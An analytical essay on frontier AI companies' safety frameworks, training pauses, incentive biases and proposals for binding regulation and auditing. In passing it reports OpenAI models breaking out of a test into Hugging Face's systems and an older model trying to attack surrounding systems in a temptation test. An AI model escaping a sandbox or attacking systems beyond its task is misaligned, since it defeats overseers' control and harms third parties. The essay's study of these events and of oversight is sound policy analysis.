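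OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, partly because it thinks many of the solutions have to come from society. A critic replies in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society could not cope with the extreme persuasive ability in the framework's first version, even with warning. In effect, OpenAI treated its limited influence over the risk as a reason to leave it out of its minimum standard. But a company that cannot mitigate a danger can still decline to build the model that creates it, so leaving the risk out is a mistake if the standard is meant to determine when to stop.

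OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is vague because it includes no number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards commit the company to little because they give no level of assurance. A safeguard that misses 10% of dangerous requests and one that misses 0.1% could both pass. A group of OpenAI's own leaders assesses the safeguards, senior management can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

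An exception also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions slow a race to the bottom but do not rule one out, since two companies could take turns lowering their standards.

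OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. The framework sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, and also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but still decides for itself what is acceptable.

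### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. The month before, it had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

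OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By September 1 the company had concluded that Astra was indeed at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

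The pause was expensive. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that investigating the Hugging Face incident had used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company also reported improvement in a test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

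This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up time and money for safety, but weaker evidence that its framework made it do so. The pause followed a public embarrassment, and smaller training runs continued. The framework's 2025 text did not specify the Critical safeguards, so OpenAI wrote the requirements when it already had the model, and judged within 25 days that the model met them. It may have judged correctly, but it had a financial interest in the result because every week of delay cost it money.

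OpenAI has since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration for now. Such a requirement would answer Brundage's worry about the burden of proof, because developers would need evidence of safety to continue instead of evidence of danger to stop.

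### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy was firmer. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it matched safeguards to capability levels and committed the company to pausing if it could not keep risk acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies shared.

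Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

One argument against a developer stopping alone is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

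Whether this argument works depends on numbers that Anthropic does not give. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and its rivals add four. If the careful developer stops, its own point disappears, so stopping raises the total risk only if the rivals' contribution grows to more than five points, for example because they lose access to its safety research or take over its customers. If their contribution grows to only 4.5 points, stopping lowers the total risk. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen, so nobody has had to make this estimate for a real decision.

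In place of the old rule, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This applies weighing to the company as a whole. One of the main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors, to rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

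Some firm commitments remain, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
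| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises applies in a close race against careless rivals, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but it has not promised one.

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed judging problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, argued for the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Mowshowitz is mainly concerned about how abandoning the commitments affects trust. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic's employees had never described the old policy as conditional on what other companies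 did, and calls the change to a conditional policy "massive".

The critics are right that a promise is worth little if a company can withdraw it just before it becomes difficult to keep. But the old rule also had a weakness, because a strict rule with a vague trigger gives a company a reason to keep finding that it has not reached the trigger. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached an important threshold for AI research, and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like".

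The revised policy has already faced a test of this kind. One of its thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 stock-market filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Meeting it requires stronger plans for security and monitoring, and outside review of the company's risk reports, but does not by itself require a pause.

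Google DeepMind's approach is closer to OpenAI's. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets critical capability levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it, and it extends these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. DeepMind also notes that some safeguards do much less good unless other developers adopt them. All three companies accept minimum standards in principle but worry about being the only one to keep them.

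### Why a developer's estimates may be skewed

A developer loses sales when it delays, while other people suffer much of the harm that delay would prevent. The Delphi panel's answers fit this pattern, since panelists considered the public and users most vulnerable and developers among the most responsible.

Suppose that a month's delay would cost a developer $100 million and remove $300 million of expected harm. The developer would bear a tenth of that harm itself, through lawsuits and lost customers. Society would gain $200 million on net from the delay, but the developer would lose $70 million. Even with perfectly accurate estimates, a developer that considers only its own interests would not delay unless a month removed more than $1 billion of expected harm.

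A developer's estimates are unlikely to be neutral. If reasonable experts think delaying a model's release would prevent anywhere from $50 million to $600 million of harm, a manager who wants to release it can choose a figure near the bottom and defend it sincerely. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

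The list of options matters even more than the estimates. As with concentration of power, a developer that counts only its safety team's work will underrate "how much we can affect" a risk. If the team could remove $5 million of harm in a month and a delay could remove $300 million, leaving delay off the list makes the company's influence look 60 times smaller, even if every estimate is accurate.

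Bias can also lead a company to exaggerate future dangers, because they make its product sound powerful or because strict rules would burden its competitors. Some developers do accept losses. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he heads, has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders have little way of checking how often it chose to protect its revenue or lead instead.

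### The safety-usefulness tradeoff model

Some safety researchers use a simple model to predict which precautions a developer will take. Each precaution makes an AI system safer but less useful, because it adds cost or delay or blocks some legitimate work. The developer will give up only so much usefulness, so it chooses the precautions that add the most safety for each unit of usefulness lost. In this model, the safety budget is the total usefulness the developer will give up. Unlike the fixed budget of engineer-months, it can grow if someone persuades the company.

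Suppose a developer will give up $20 million of usefulness and can choose among three precautions:

| Precaution | Harm removed | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the model's actions | $40 million | $10 million |
| Isolating it from the internet | $30 million | $10 million |
| Releasing it more slowly | $20 million | $10 million |

The developer adopts the first two measures, which removes $70 million of harm. If researchers halve the cost of both, the developer can also afford the slower release, and the harm removed rises to $90 million. The result is the same if its employees instead persuade it to give up $30 million of usefulness. Better techniques and a larger budget both help because the developer cares less about safety than the people trying to influence it. Those people might change its mind with new evidence, or valuable staff might threaten to leave.

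The case is different for a developer that shares their values but is rushing because less careful rivals are close behind. Its AI may be useful partly because it makes the world safer, for instance by finding weaknesses in hospitals' software before criminals do. If so, the harm a precaution removes and the usefulness it sacrifices can both be measured in terms of safety. A reasonable developer would adopt all three precautions without persuasion. It would also reject a fourth that removed $10 million of harm but sacrificed $15 million of protection elsewhere, and pressing it to accept would make the world $5 million worse off. Such a developer would still benefit from better techniques, but not from a larger budget.

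Companies under pressure tend to say they are in this second position. Anthropic assumes something similar when it argues against pausing unilaterally. An outsider who accepts this description should therefore ask for the estimates behind it, particularly of how much harm the company's models prevent.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, politicians or the general public, because the developer then chooses whatever satisfies them. If the public wants a prominent warning label that costs $10 million and removes $2 million of harm, the developer may adopt the label and the monitoring, and remove $42 million of harm instead of $70 million. With a larger budget, the developer might just add more labels.

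In that situation, researchers need to ask which precautions outsiders can understand, demand and check. A method that works only when applied carefully is a poor choice for a regulator to impose on a reluctant company. Monitoring and isolation are better candidates because an outside team can test whether they work by attacking them.

### Proposals to slow development

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of the signatories presumably stood to lose money from a slowdown, which makes their concern more credible. The request also addresses the companies' main excuse for not stopping, which is that they would have to stop alone. If a company could verify that its rivals had slowed down,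 it could slow down with them. People would still have to decide when to use the tools.

Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

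A rule that applies to every developer can reduce what each one loses by complying. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $100 million, of which $70 million comes from customers who switch to rivals. If the rivals must wait too, the cost falls to $30 million, which equals the developer's own share of the harm that the delay would prevent. The delay then no longer conflicts with the developer's interests, and the developer has less reason to bias its estimates. This is a strong argument for binding rules over voluntary ones, though it weakens if important competitors are in countries that do not adopt the rule.

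Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to look for problems. The first of Anthropic's testing incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A 90-day wait would have ended months before the discovery. The proposal for evaluators inside companies may therefore matter more than the length of the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

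David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want the government to write rules that protect them from competition. This suspicion is reasonable. If complying costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%. Established companies also have the most staff available to advise the people who write the rules.

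The charge does not show that the rules are bad, since a rule can help Anthropic and still prevent a disaster. The charge also fits some rules better than others. Expensive paperwork favours large companies, but a compulsory wait before using a stronger model to build the next one would burden the leading company most. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier and by letting people without a stake in the industry set the standards.

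The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check.

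An auditor whom the company selects and pays has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports partly address this. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, should not depend entirely on AI developers for their income, and need approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

What auditors examine matters as much as who pays them. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual review of whether it has followed its policy. The review covers procedure, not results, so a company could weaken its policy and still pass, provided it had announced the change properly. An audit would be more useful if the auditors asked for the options the developer rejected, including delay, and the estimates it used to reject them.
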